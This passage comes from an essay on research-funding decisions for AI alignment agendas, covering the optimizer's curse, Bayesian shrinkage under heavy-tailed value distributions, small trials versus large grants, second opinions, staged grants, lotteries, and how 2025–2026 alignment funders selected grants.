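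The verdict could change again, because in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons mostly don't mix unrelated concepts, which would undercut the reason for building sparse autoencoders. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of one large model found one main function for about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity). His earlier project had found only about 2% of neurons readable. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. A funder who asked experts what sparse autoencoders were worth would have heard different answers in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

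### How useful is weak foresight?

A funder can combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the values of agendas follow the lognormal distribution that fits leading scientists' papers, and evaluators' ratings follow a bell curve. The table shows the results of funding the top-rated tenth of agendas, depending on how closely ratings track the logarithm of true value.

| Correlation between rating and log value | Average value of the chosen agendas (average agenda = 1) | Chance that an agenda in the true top 1% is among them |
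|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 85% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.2, close to the adjusted NIH figure, the funder would do nearly twice as well as a lottery but still miss almost four in five of the biggest hits. Weak foresight helps this much because agendas differ so much in value. If the logarithm of value had a standard deviation of 0.3, the same correlation would raise the average value of the funded agendas by only 11% over a lottery.

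The funder should still shrink the ratings heavily. If ratings were perfect, an agenda rated three standard deviations above the average would be worth about 46 times as much as the average agenda. With a correlation of 0.2, it is worth about 2.8 times as much. An agenda rated two standard deviations above the average would be worth 7.3 times as much if ratings were perfect, but is worth just under twice as much with a correlation of 0.2. The highest-rated agendas lose the largest share of their apparent value but stay at the top of the list.

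This most resembles the earlier error model with lognormal values and errors that multiply. In the model behind the Bing experiments, errors are so small compared with the best ideas that a funder can take the highest estimates almost literally. The data support that model much less, because reviewers of research disagree far too much for their errors to be that small.

The data also don't show the opposite extreme, in which a higher estimate means a lower expected value. The NIH's best-scored grants did better on average, and the one clearly negative correlation in the study by Si and colleagues comes from only 24 ideas. But review scores could hardly reveal such a pattern, because an evaluator who can give at most 10 out of 10 can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Errors that large are easy to make when estimating how much an agenda would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and Cooke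 found errors of that size when he checked experts' numerical forecasts against real quantities.

Nobody has run a similar check on alignment agendas. It could not be done with citations, because an agenda that gave developers false confidence in a dangerous system might be cited thousands of times even though its value was negative.

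## Can a funder know the prior well enough to rely on it?

A funder of alignment research can't learn the prior from past results, because hardly any past agenda has an agreed value. The funder can still rule out some priors, find out which decisions depend on which of the remaining priors is right, and usually do better than by taking estimates literally. The tail of the prior matters most to hits-based funding, but it is the hardest part to estimate.

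### How companies estimate a prior

With bell curves, the procedure is short.

1. Collect the estimates from many past cases and calculate their variance, which is τ² + σ².
2. Find the error variance σ² separately, for example by repeating some of the measurements.
3. Subtract it. The remainder is τ², the variance of the true values.
4. Use the average estimate as the prior mean, assuming the errors are unbiased.

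Bing, Amazon and Meta can do this because they run experiments constantly and know roughly how noisy each one is.

Suppose an alignment funder had 30 past estimates with a variance of 2, and somehow knew that the error variance was 1. Its best guess would be that it should keep half of each estimate. But 30 cases are so few that the 95% confidence interval for this fraction runs from 21% to 72%.

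A real funder is worse off because it doesn't know the error variance, and people still disagree about how valuable RLHF was. The field also changes quickly. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became a research agenda only after models began to reason in writing, so the value of agendas from ten years ago may be a poor guide to the value of today's.

### How many cases does a tail exponent need?

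Estimating a tail takes far more data. If *n* true values follow a power law above a known minimum, the usual estimate of α is *n* divided by the sum of ln(*v*/minimum). Its standard error is roughly α/√*n*, so *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (Forbes, 2023) recommends a sample of at least 400α² to estimate α to within 0.1, which is 900 cases when α = 1.5.

The table shows what a funder could conclude from smaller samples if the fitted α came out at 1.5.

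| Agendas in the tail | 95% interval for α | Share of all value held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 to 2.6 | 6% to almost everything |
| 30 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 9% to 95% |
| 100 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 13% to 44% |
| 900 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 18% to 27% |

With 30 agendas in the tail, the funder can't tell whether value is moderately concentrated or belongs almost entirely to a few hits. In the computer science data, the power law covered only the top 3 or 4% of papers. At that rate, a funder would need 750 to 1,000 agendas to find 30 in the tail.

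Uncertainty about α hardly matters if evaluators' errors are additive, normal and small, but it matters a great deal if the errors are multiplicative. If evaluators are typically off by a factor of 10, an estimate of one million shrinks to about 66,000 when α is at the bottom of the interval estimated from 30 agendas, and to about 260 when α is at the top.

Global health has better data, but its exponent is still uncertain. *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* fits a power law to published estimates for 93 health interventions and gets an α of 1.11. In simulations with samples of the same size, the fitted exponent had a standard deviation of 0.27. Forbes's formula, which assumes exact values and a known minimum, would give a standard deviation of only about 0.11.

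The fit also describes *estimated* cost-effectiveness, and estimation errors make a tail look heavier than it is. The post simulates this by multiplying true values by lognormal errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log value, a true α of about 1.15 would produce the observed 1.11. If the standard deviation is 1 (typical errors of a factor of 2.7), the true α would be about 1.8. A funder who fitted a tail to evaluators' estimates of alignment agendas would also overestimate how heavy it is, probably by more, and would then shrink the biggest claims too little.

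A lognormal distribution fits the 93 interventions well too. SoGive's *Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact* also finds it unclear which distribution the impact of charities follows. Small samples often leave this unclear because lognormal and power-law distributions differ mainly at extreme values, and small samples contain few or none of these. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that researchers can "rarely, if ever, be certain" that a quantity follows a power law.

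### Which agendas belong in the comparison?

Even with plenty of data, the funder would have to decide which past cases to compare an agenda with, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. If a physicist who has never worked on AI proposes a new theory of how to keep AI systems under control, the funder could compare the proposal with other scientific research, other alignment research, or other attempts by outsiders to solve a field's problems.

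Suppose an evaluator who is typically off by a factor of 10 values the agenda at 1,000, on a scale where the median alignment agenda is worth 1. The priors below are lognormal, and their medians are invented. The spread of 6.3 comes from the citations of leading scientists.

| Reference class | Median value | Typical spread | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alignment research | 1 | factor of 6.3 | 42 |
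| All scientific research | 0.1 | factor of 6.3 | 10 |
| Outsiders' attempts | 0.01 | factor of 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Outsiders' attempts, more varied | 0.01 | factor of 20 | 74 |

A funder with a safe alternative worth 20 would support the physicist in the first and last cases and refuse in the other two. The last two cases differ only in spread. Even if most attempts by outsiders fail, that isn't enough reason to dismiss one with a very high estimate, because the value of the rare successes also matters.

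A narrower reference class is more relevant, as established stars would have been for Clemente, but it contains fewer cases, and the narrow classes for alignment research contain almost none.

The funder could instead treat the four priors as equally plausible and average them using Bayes' rule. This gives about 41, close to the first row, because an estimate of 1,000 is much more likely under that prior than under the others. But this calculation assumes that evaluators are equally accurate about all four kinds of agenda. If they find outsiders' proposals harder to judge, a large overestimate would count as evidence that the agenda belongs in a better class.

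### Chris Smith's objection

Chris Smith was a research analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, and for most of that time he was mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness models. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argues that Bayesian corrections may work very well for an organisation with a long record of estimates and precisely measured results. Most philanthropic funders have no such record, so people suggest getting the prior some other way. Smith thinks this usually replaces one hard problem with another that is at least as hard, which he calls a "wrong-way reduction", a term he takes from the writer David Chapman.

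Asking an expert can be better than following the suggestion to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. Smith imagines a charity that gives out a vitamin at three times the dose researchers found to work well. Nobody has data on the higher dose, so an analyst assumes a 50% chance that the benefit rises faster than the dose and a 50% chance that it rises more slowly, instead of asking a vitamin expert.

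A funder could also use intuition to set the prior, as Karnofsky did in 2011. Smith takes intuitions seriously but doubts that they have the form of a probability distribution. When asked for the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. A funder who multiplies several numbers like these could reach almost any ranking.

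He is right that shrinking estimates with a guessed prior won't necessarily prevent disappointment. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that Bayesian estimates are unbiased only if the prior matches the actual distribution. In the earlier example of three worthless options, the highest estimate averages 0.85. A decision maker who guesses that true values have a standard deviation of 1 will shrink this to 0.42 and still be disappointed by that amount. With a guess of 3, the disappointment is 0.76.

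The funder also can't test its prior by checking how good its chosen agendas look after shrinkage. *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) shows that evaluating decisions with the same model used to choose them leaves the model's errors uncorrected and often predicts large improvements where none exist.

### Can a funder do without a prior?

The usual reply to Smith is that everyone has a prior, whether or not they write it down. Smith quotes a version of this from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people have to turn all their uncertainty into probabilities in order to act.

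The reply is correct for a funder who takes estimates literally. In the standard formula, keeping the whole estimate means setting *w* to 1, which requires an infinitely wide prior. This treats an agenda worth a trillion as being as likely as one worth 1. A funder who ignores speculative estimates sets *w* to 0, which is also a strong assumption. Refusing to state a prior only makes these assumptions harder for others to criticise.

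Even a rough prior can be useful. Suppose the funder should keep a fraction *w* of the distance between its estimate and the prior mean, but keeps *w*′ instead. Its figure will be wrong by |*w*′ − *w*| times that distance, while taking the estimate literally would make it wrong by 1 − *w* times that distance. If *w* is a half or less, the first error can't be larger than the second, whatever fraction the funder chose. In most of the grant programmes described earlier, reviewers' ratings had a correlation below 0.5, so even a crude guess at the spread should have improved the average accuracy of high estimates.

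This result requires the prior to have the right mean. It also assumes that the correct fraction is the same for every estimate, so it can fail when value is heavy-tailed. A wrong guess can also change the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others.

Smith responds to the more general claim that good decision methods are approximations to Bayesian ones. He accepts that someone could describe a successful method this way afterwards, but doubts that people will find good methods by trying to approximate the Bayesian ideal. He cites venture capitalists, who rarely do Bayesian calculations even though they have a lot of money at stake. They are a weak example, since venture funds as a group haven't clearly beaten the stock market after adjusting for risk.

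GiveWell describes its compromise in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023). Its staff apply sceptical adjustments to individual inputs instead of shrinking the final cost-effectiveness figure, because they find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether the final figure is. For example, they keep only 13% of the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income, but hardly discount the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine. GiveWell doesn't write these priors as formal distributions, and it admits that it can't tell whether most of its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true values.

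It rejected a proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of possible results. That rule would be very bad for hits-based funding, because a grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing has a 20th percentile of zero, however large the possible success.

Smith suggests evaluating each opportunity with several models and favouring opportunities that look good under most of them, though he gives no formula for this. An alignment funder can do the same with priors by repeating the calculation with each one it finds believable. If an agenda beats the alternatives every time, the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision. If the answer changes, as it did for the physicist, the funder at least knows which assumption to investigate.

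### When the average is infinite

Some priors make expected values useless because the average is infinite. Suppose the values of agendas follow a power law with α = 1 and a minimum of 1. Agendas worth between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 to the average. Those worth between 10 and 100 are a tenth as common but ten times as valuable, so they add another 2.3, as does every further tenfold band. With α = 0.8, each band adds about 1.6 times as much as the one before.

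If an agenda has a 50% chance of a value drawn from this distribution and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is infinite. The same is true if the chance is 1%. The agenda with the 50% chance is better, but a funder can't tell the two apart by comparing expected values.

Assessing the agendas makes the posterior mean finite if errors are normal, but not if there is any chance that an estimate contains no information about its agenda. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the evaluator read the wrong proposal. The posterior then gives a little weight to the original prior, whose mean is infinite, so the posterior mean is infinite too. Every agenda on the list would again have the same expected value.

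The data can't rule out this case. The interval from 30 agendas extends down to about 1, and the health interventions' value of 1.11 is well within one standard deviation of 1.

### The cap on risk reduction

The average value is finite if value has a maximum. Suppose the funder measures an agenda's value by how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and that probability is 10%. No agenda can reduce it by more than 10 percentage points, so the distribution of value can't follow a power law beyond that point.

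In the table, the least valuable agenda reduces the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, and I count that as 1 unit.

| α | Average with no cap | Cap of 10 points | Cap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | infinite | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | infinite | 36 | 21 |

The cap hardly affects the average when α is 1.5, but it has a large effect when α is 0.8. The last column could describe a funder who thinks the total risk is only 1%, or one who thinks it is 10% but that no single agenda could remove more than a tenth of it. With α = 0.8 and a cap of 10 points, only about one agenda in 1,900 removes a tenth of the risk or more, but those agendas account for 41% of the average. The cap makes the average finite, but the funder still has to judge whether any single agenda could remove that much risk, which is difficult.

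A cap also makes very high estimates shrink more than they would under an uncapped heavy-tailed prior. In an earlier example with α = 1.5 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 had a posterior mean of 9.75. If 10 is also the highest possible value, the posterior mean falls to about 9.1, because the true value can't be above the estimate and any error must have been upward.

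When errors are multiplicative, the cap has a larger effect on claims near it. Suppose evaluators are typically off by a factor of 3, α is 1.5 and the cap is 10 points. A claim of 1 point is worth 0.30 points with or without the cap. The cap lowers the value of a 5-point claim from 1.5 to 1.3 points, and the value of a 10-point claim from 3.0 to 2.2.

The same limit applies to all agendas together. If one removes 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk, the others can remove at most 2 between them, so a funder shouldn't add up separate estimates as if each agenda were the only one. The limit on harm is much higher, since a bad agenda could in principle raise a 10% risk by up to 90 points.

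Some people place enormous value on preventing a catastrophe because they count all future generations. Counting them multiplies the value of every alignment agenda by the same number, so it doesn't change how the agendas rank, but it does matter when the funder compares alignment with other causes.

### Planning for one's own optimism

Without a cap, a funder might hope to protect itself by expecting its own estimates to be too optimistic. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) examines this idea in a dialogue between Pascal and Arnauld. In its version of the mugging, a stranger promises Pascal a vast number of happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him.

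Pascal expects to meet another mugger tomorrow. Half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, and the other half 1 in 10²⁰. Pascal can't tell which kind he is facing any better than a coin toss could. The mugger will ask Pascal to estimate the chance, then offer enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 wallets.

Whatever Pascal guesses, the average chance that the mugger is honest is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the mugger will offer 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are really worth only 0.75 wallets, so Pascal should plan to refuse, even though he knows the deal will look good at the time. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, worth about 7,500 wallets, and he should plan to accept.

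Pascal's guesses about the two muggers contain no information, so ordinary shrinkage moves both guesses all the way to the average, which raises the low one. He should therefore accept the offer from the mugger who seems *less* trustworthy. Pascal objects that he could ignore his guesses. Arnauld agrees in this simple case, but replies that real judgements contain some information, and that Pascal could also misjudge how much.

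Arnauld adds a reason to expect overestimates of very small chances. If the true chance is 1 in 10¹⁵, and a guess is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average guess is about five times the truth. A funder has the same problem when staff estimate a tiny chance that an agenda will transform the field. The funder would be wise to set the discount before anyone gets excited about a particular proposal.

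But Russell's characters find that any such discount is finite, so a large enough promise still overcomes it. A cap on value prevents this. If the total risk is 10%, an agenda with a one-in-a-million chance of success can't be worth more than 0.00001 percentage points, a tenth of the value of the worst agenda in the table above.

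## Should a funder make a few large bets or many small tests?

A funder can learn more about an agenda by paying for some of the research. With a fixed budget, it can investigate a few agendas thoroughly or try many briefly. If value has a heavy enough tail, many brief trials are better, because even a crude test can detect the biggest hits. This applies only partly to alignment research, where a small grant may reveal little and some projects could do harm before anyone has evaluated them.

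### Why the dividing line is three

The main result comes from Azevedo and colleagues, the economists who studied Bing. Their 2018 draft, revised and published in 2020, models a firm with many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. A test on *n* users gives an estimate with normal error of variance σ²/*n*, and the firm then adopts every idea with a positive posterior mean. The average idea is slightly harmful, so without tests the firm would reject them all. A test is therefore valuable only if it can change that decision.

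The draft gives a rough argument for how the value of a test depends on its size, assuming the true values follow a power law with tail exponent α.

1. A test on *n* users has a standard error of σ/√*n*.
2. The firm adopts an idea only if its result is at least five standard errors above average, which excludes nearly all the lucky duds.
3. It will then catch almost every idea whose true value is more than seven standard errors above average, or about 7σ/√*n*.
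4. To get the value of the test, multiply each true value above that line by its probability density, which is proportional to *v* to the power −(α + 1), and add up the results. The total is proportional to *n* to the power (α − 1)/2.

Halving a test's standard error takes four times as many users. It also halves the smallest hit that the firm can detect, which multiplies the test's value by 2^(α − 1). If α is 3, the value quadruples too, so the firm gains nothing by concentrating its users on fewer tests or spreading them over more. With a heavier tail (α below 3), the value less than quadruples, so the firm does better by spreading its users over more tests.

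By the same formula, splitting one test into *k* smaller tests of different ideas multiplies the total value by *k* to the power (3 − α)/2.

| Tail exponent α | Value of ten small tests, relative to one test with the same total number of users |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.1 |

The full proof replaces the five standard errors with the best possible cutoff, which rises very slowly as tests get smaller, and gives the same dividing line. The firm should test every idea if α is below 3, but only some of its ideas if α is above 3 and users are scarce enough. Azevedo and colleagues point out that an earlier theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, which suggested that a very small amount of information is almost worthless, effectively assumed that value has a limit.

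How many ideas to test depends on how scarce the test subjects are. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) work out the value of a test when the effects of ideas follow a bell curve. In their example, a firm has 1,000 business units, such as shops, and the average idea would cut its revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Their formula gives a value of about 0.013% of revenue for testing an idea in 10 shops and about 0.14%, roughly ten times as much, for testing it in 40. But testing it in 160 shops is worth only about 0.31%. A firm with 40 shops to spare should therefore test one idea in all of them, while a firm with 4,000 should test about a hundred ideas in 40 shops each.

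So when the tail is light, a test has a minimum useful size, and a funder with a large budget may still want many tests of that size. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted bell curves to past experiments at Netflix. They concluded that the company should test many more ideas with fewer users each if tests cost nothing to run, but that the answer is more complicated when tests have costs.

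### Bing's small tests

The 2018 draft kept 1,466 of 1,505 Bing experiments after further checks. For Bing's main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, it estimated α at 1.15. The 2019 paper by Azevedo and colleagues uses 1.31. Both values are far below 3, so Bing should run many small tests.

Its average test used about 20 million users. According to the draft, a test with 1 million would have captured 75% of the value. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%. A later version of the paper, quoted in the marketing newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, puts the increase at 17.05% and finds that the top 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of past gains.

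These estimates assume that the extra ideas would be as good as the ones Bing already tests. This seems plausible, because Bing was probably discarding ideas about as good as the ones it kept. In the area of Bing with the most detailed records, about 20% of ideas failed an earlier check and never reached users, and preliminary analysis suggested that this check predicted real results poorly.

However, the answer depends on what the firm measures. For two measures of long-run use, which Bing's engineers consider more important, the draft estimated α at about 4 and 3.8, which would favour large tests. Both estimates are uncertain, because the measured effects varied about as much as they would from sampling error alone. An alignment funder faces a similar choice between a quick measure, such as a benchmark score, and the effect on safety years later. Even if benchmark gains are heavy-tailed,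 small tests may not be the best way to find agendas that improve safety.

### Small tests need more shrinkage

A funder that runs many small tests still has to shrink each result before deciding whether to act on it, and smaller tests need more shrinkage.

In the example with the shops, the firm should adopt an idea if its measured gain in revenue exceeds 180% divided by the number of shops in the test. The threshold is 1.1% for a test in 160 shops, 4.5% for one in 40 and 18% for one in 10. If the firm instead adopted every idea with a positive result in 10 shops, it would lose an average of about 0.8% of its revenue for each idea it tested, which is worse than running no tests.

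The same holds when value is heavy-tailed, except that the most extreme results need little shrinkage, as they did at Bing. A funder who follows this strategy should try many agendas cheaply, ignore results that are merely encouraging, and expand only the few with extraordinary results.

Applicants will often want one large grant instead of a trial. Sudijono and colleagues note that a larger test has a lower cutoff, so experimenters have a reason to ask for more users than the company should give them. Researchers seeking grants have a similar incentive.

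### How much of this applies to alignment?

The tail of value is probably heavy enough for the argument for small tests to work. The venture capital data implied an α of 1.2 or 1.3, and the citation studies that fitted power laws found values between about 1.4 and 2. Citations may instead follow a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually becomes lighter than any power law's. But the lognormal that fits leading scientists' papers falls more slowly than a power law with α = 3 until values reach about 26,000 times the median. The argument therefore still holds unless a test is so crude that it can detect only values above that.

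The more serious problems are with the tests. At Bing, even a short experiment on a few users produces an unbiased measurement, but a small research grant may pay for little more than hiring someone and setting up software. Suppose the first £50,000 of any grant produces no information, and the rest is informative in the way the theorem describes. The best size for a trial is £50,000 × 2/(3 − α), which is about £67,000 if α is 1.5, £100,000 if it is 2 and £200,000 if it is 2.5. Heavy tails still favour small grants, but each grant has to cover the setup costs and leave enough money for informative work. For agendas that need a new theory or very large models, setup could take most of the budget.

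Spending more also doesn't remove every kind of error. Early results on sparse autoencoders looked good partly because researchers compared them with weak alternatives, and a larger study with the same comparisons would have repeated the mistake. Suppose 1,000 trials include one real hit, which the trial detects, and faulty experiments make 1% of the worthless agendas look like hits too. The funder will see about eleven apparent hits, ten of them false. Having a different team repeat those eleven trials adds about 1% to the cost and, if its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, leaves an average of 0.1 false hits.

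Small tests give a funder less protection when research can do harm. Bing can drop a bad idea after showing it to some of its users for a week or two, but researchers can't take back a published method that helps developers make dangerous systems more capable. Suppose one agenda in 1,000 is worth 100, and one in 500 does 100 worth of damage as soon as someone publishes the first results. Trying all 1,000 would gain 100 and lose 200, however well the funder chose which ones to expand. Before funding even a small test, a funder therefore has to follow Open Philanthropy's advice to consider the worst plausible case, and may have to exclude some kinds of research from small tests altogether.

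### What a second opinion is worth

A funder can also test an agenda by asking someone else to assess it, which is usually cheaper than a trial. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 agendas was worth 100, the rest were worth nothing, and evaluators' errors followed a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10. An agenda with one estimate of 100 had about a 9% chance of being the valuable one, and a second, independent estimate of 100 raised this to 91%.

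The second evaluator might disagree, so the funder needs to know what the opinion is worth before hearing it. Suppose the alternative is an equally expensive project that is certain to be worth 10. After one estimate of 100, the agenda's posterior mean is 9.2, so the funder should choose the safe project. If it pays for a second opinion, it should switch to the agenda whenever the new estimate falls between about 51 and 2,170. Anything higher is more likely to be a wild error. The funder will switch about 14% of the time, and the agenda will be valuable in 61% of those cases.

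One more opinion raises the funder's average result from 10 to about 17.2. Knowing for certain whether the agenda was valuable would raise it to only 18.3, so the opinion provides most of the benefit of certainty. The opinion is worth buying if it costs less than 7.2, which is almost three-quarters of the value of the safe project.

For an agenda with a first estimate of 60, a second opinion is worth only about 0.04, because even strong support would rarely change the decision. Funders should therefore spend most of their reviewing budget on agendas that are close to being funded, instead of giving every application the same number of reviews.

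### How shared assumptions reduce the gain

The 91% figure depends on the two evaluators making unrelated errors. Evaluators of alignment research often share assumptions, for example about how soon very capable AI will arrive.

Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a shared error and an individual one. Both follow Cauchy distributions whose scales add up to 10, so each evaluator is as accurate as before. Let *q* be the individual error's share of the total scale. If both estimates are 100, the odds that the agenda is the valuable one, averaged over the possible shared errors, are 101²(1 + *q*)/(101 − 99*q*) to 999.

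| Shared part of each evaluator's error | Chance that the agenda is valuable if both estimates are 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 23% |
| All | 9% |

Even a small shared part does a lot of damage, because a single large mistake can then mislead both evaluators.

Adding more evaluators of the same kind hardly helps. If half of the error is shared, even an unlimited number of them could raise the chance to only 29%, because only their individual errors would cancel. A single evaluator with unrelated errors would help far more. So a funder should look for a second evaluator with a different view of how AI will develop, and collect the second estimate before the two evaluators talk.

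### Staged grants

A staged grant pays for a small pilot first and continues only if the results are good enough. Bing can extend a successful idea to all its users almost for free, but a research funder has to pay for both the pilot and the expansion, so every pilot takes money away from full grants.

Suppose a funder has 800 applications and enough money for 60 full grants, and a pilot costs a tenth as much as a full grant. The funder could give full grants to the 60 applications that reviewers rate highest, or it could run pilots of the 300 rated highest and give full grants to the 30 with the best results. Assume that reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.2 with the logarithm of true value, that the pilots' errors are independent, and that the pilots produce nothing useful themselves. The table gives the total value of the full grants, counting the average agenda as 1.

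| | 60 full grants | 300 pilots, then 30 full grants |
|---|---|---|
| Values as unequal as leading scientists' citations, pilot correlation 0.5 | 114 | 146 |
| Same values, pilot correlation 0.2 | 114 | 74 |
| Much more equal values (standard deviation 0.3 in log value), pilot correlation 0.5 | 67 | 41 |

In the first row, staging raises the total by more than a quarter. If a pilot is no more informative than a reviewer, it wastes half the budget. In the last row, the agendas are so similar that the funder loses by being selective and should support as many as it can.

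With the unequal values, pilots are worthwhile if their results correlate with the logarithm of true value at about 0.38 or higher. No one knows whether alignment pilots reach that figure. There is some reason for optimism, because the two NeurIPS committees agreed more closely about finished papers than grant reviewers usually do about proposals.

### Reserving money for high-variance proposals

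A funder that already ranks proposals by posterior mean has little reason to reserve part of its budget for full grants to proposals that will probably fail but could be enormously valuable. The reserve would only move money towards proposals with a lower expected value.

Favoring risky proposals makes more sense for pilots, because the funder can stop after a bad result. Suppose a full grant costs 1 unit of value. A safe proposal is certain to be worth 1, so funding it yields no net gain. A risky proposal has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is also 1. If a pilot costs 0.2 and reveals whether the risky proposal is worth 10 or nothing, the funder makes the full grant only one time in ten, for a gain of 10 − 1 = 9. The average gain after paying for the pilot is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

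Azevedo and colleagues similarly suggest that companies look for ideas with a lower average result but a greater chance of an extreme one. A funder that does this risks teaching applicants to describe ordinary work as high-variance. It could limit that risk by reserving the money for pilots only and having a separate panel decide which ones to continue.

### Lotteries

If reviewers can't tell which of two proposals is better, the funder could draw lots. The value lost depends on how many proposals are in the lottery. With the same 800 applications and reviewers, funding the top 60 gives a total value of 114. Funding the top 40 and drawing lots for the other 20 places among proposals ranked 41 to 80 loses about 1% of that value. Choosing all 60 by lot from the top 120 loses about 11%, and choosing them by lot from all 800 loses almost half.

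A narrow lottery therefore gives up little expected value, and it saves reviewers from arguing over differences they can't measure. Because chance alone decides which proposals in the band win, the funder could follow up both winners and losers to find out how much difference its money made, which is evidence few funders have. The top-rated proposals should stay out of the lottery, since they are the most likely to include a hit when value is heavy-tailed.

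### How alignment funders chose in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in 2025 and made its first awards from a pool of about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives a typical grant range of £50,000 to £1 million. The 60 winners received an average of about £450,000 each. At £50,000 each, the same money could have paid for 540 trials, or about two-thirds of the applications.

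Both stages of the selection took place before any research was done. According to the UK AI Security Institute, staff helped the 101 shortlisted applicants refine their theory of change, plan and budget before expert reviewers saw the full proposals. This help can make proposals easier to assess, but it can also make weak ones more persuasive. It may also introduce the staff's assumptions into proposals that the second group of reviewers is supposed to judge independently.

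Another programme at the UK AI Security Institute, on the safety of AI systems as society uses them, relied more on outsiders. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the institute chose 20. Using different people at each stage should reduce shared errors, but only if they don't all rely on the same claims in the application.

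Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, both seeks out projects and accepts applications. People who work with its staff through the MATS research programme write assessments of a possible project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, interview outside experts, and encourage researchers to take on neglected work, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. They also process unsolicited proposals. For AI governance, Coefficient Giving asks for a short expression of interest and evaluates each one as it comes in. A funder that evaluates proposals as they arrive compares each with a minimum standard instead of ranking a whole batch, but the optimizer's curse still applies, because overestimated proposals are more likely to pass.

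Two other funders have combined their evaluators' opinions in nearly opposite ways. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, has had its managers score applications from −5 to 5 and compared the average with a funding bar. Negative scores let a manager vote against a project that could do harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked several recommenders how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. Its procedure tends to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them find acceptable.

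A funder who follows the most enthusiastic evaluator can support unusual proposals that a cautious majority would reject, but will also tend to choose proposals that have been overestimated. If six evaluators make independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate will be about 1.27 standard deviations too high on average. Averaging the estimates avoids this bias when errors are normal, though one extreme score can still distort the average. With either method, the funder would need to shrink the resulting estimate.

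Neither the UK AI Security Institute's list of steps for the Alignment Project nor the MATS page's description of work at Coefficient Giving includes discounting high scores. Both are short summaries, and staff may well discount informally. GiveWell publishes its sceptical adjustments, but it mostly evaluates global health charities.

Discounting scores changes which proposals win only if some scores are more reliable than others. The Alignment Project's reviewers probably judge some fields better than others, since its 60 winners work in areas as different as mathematics, learning theory and economics. If the institute kept its reviewers' separate scores, it could correlate them within each field to get an upper limit on how much of each score to keep.
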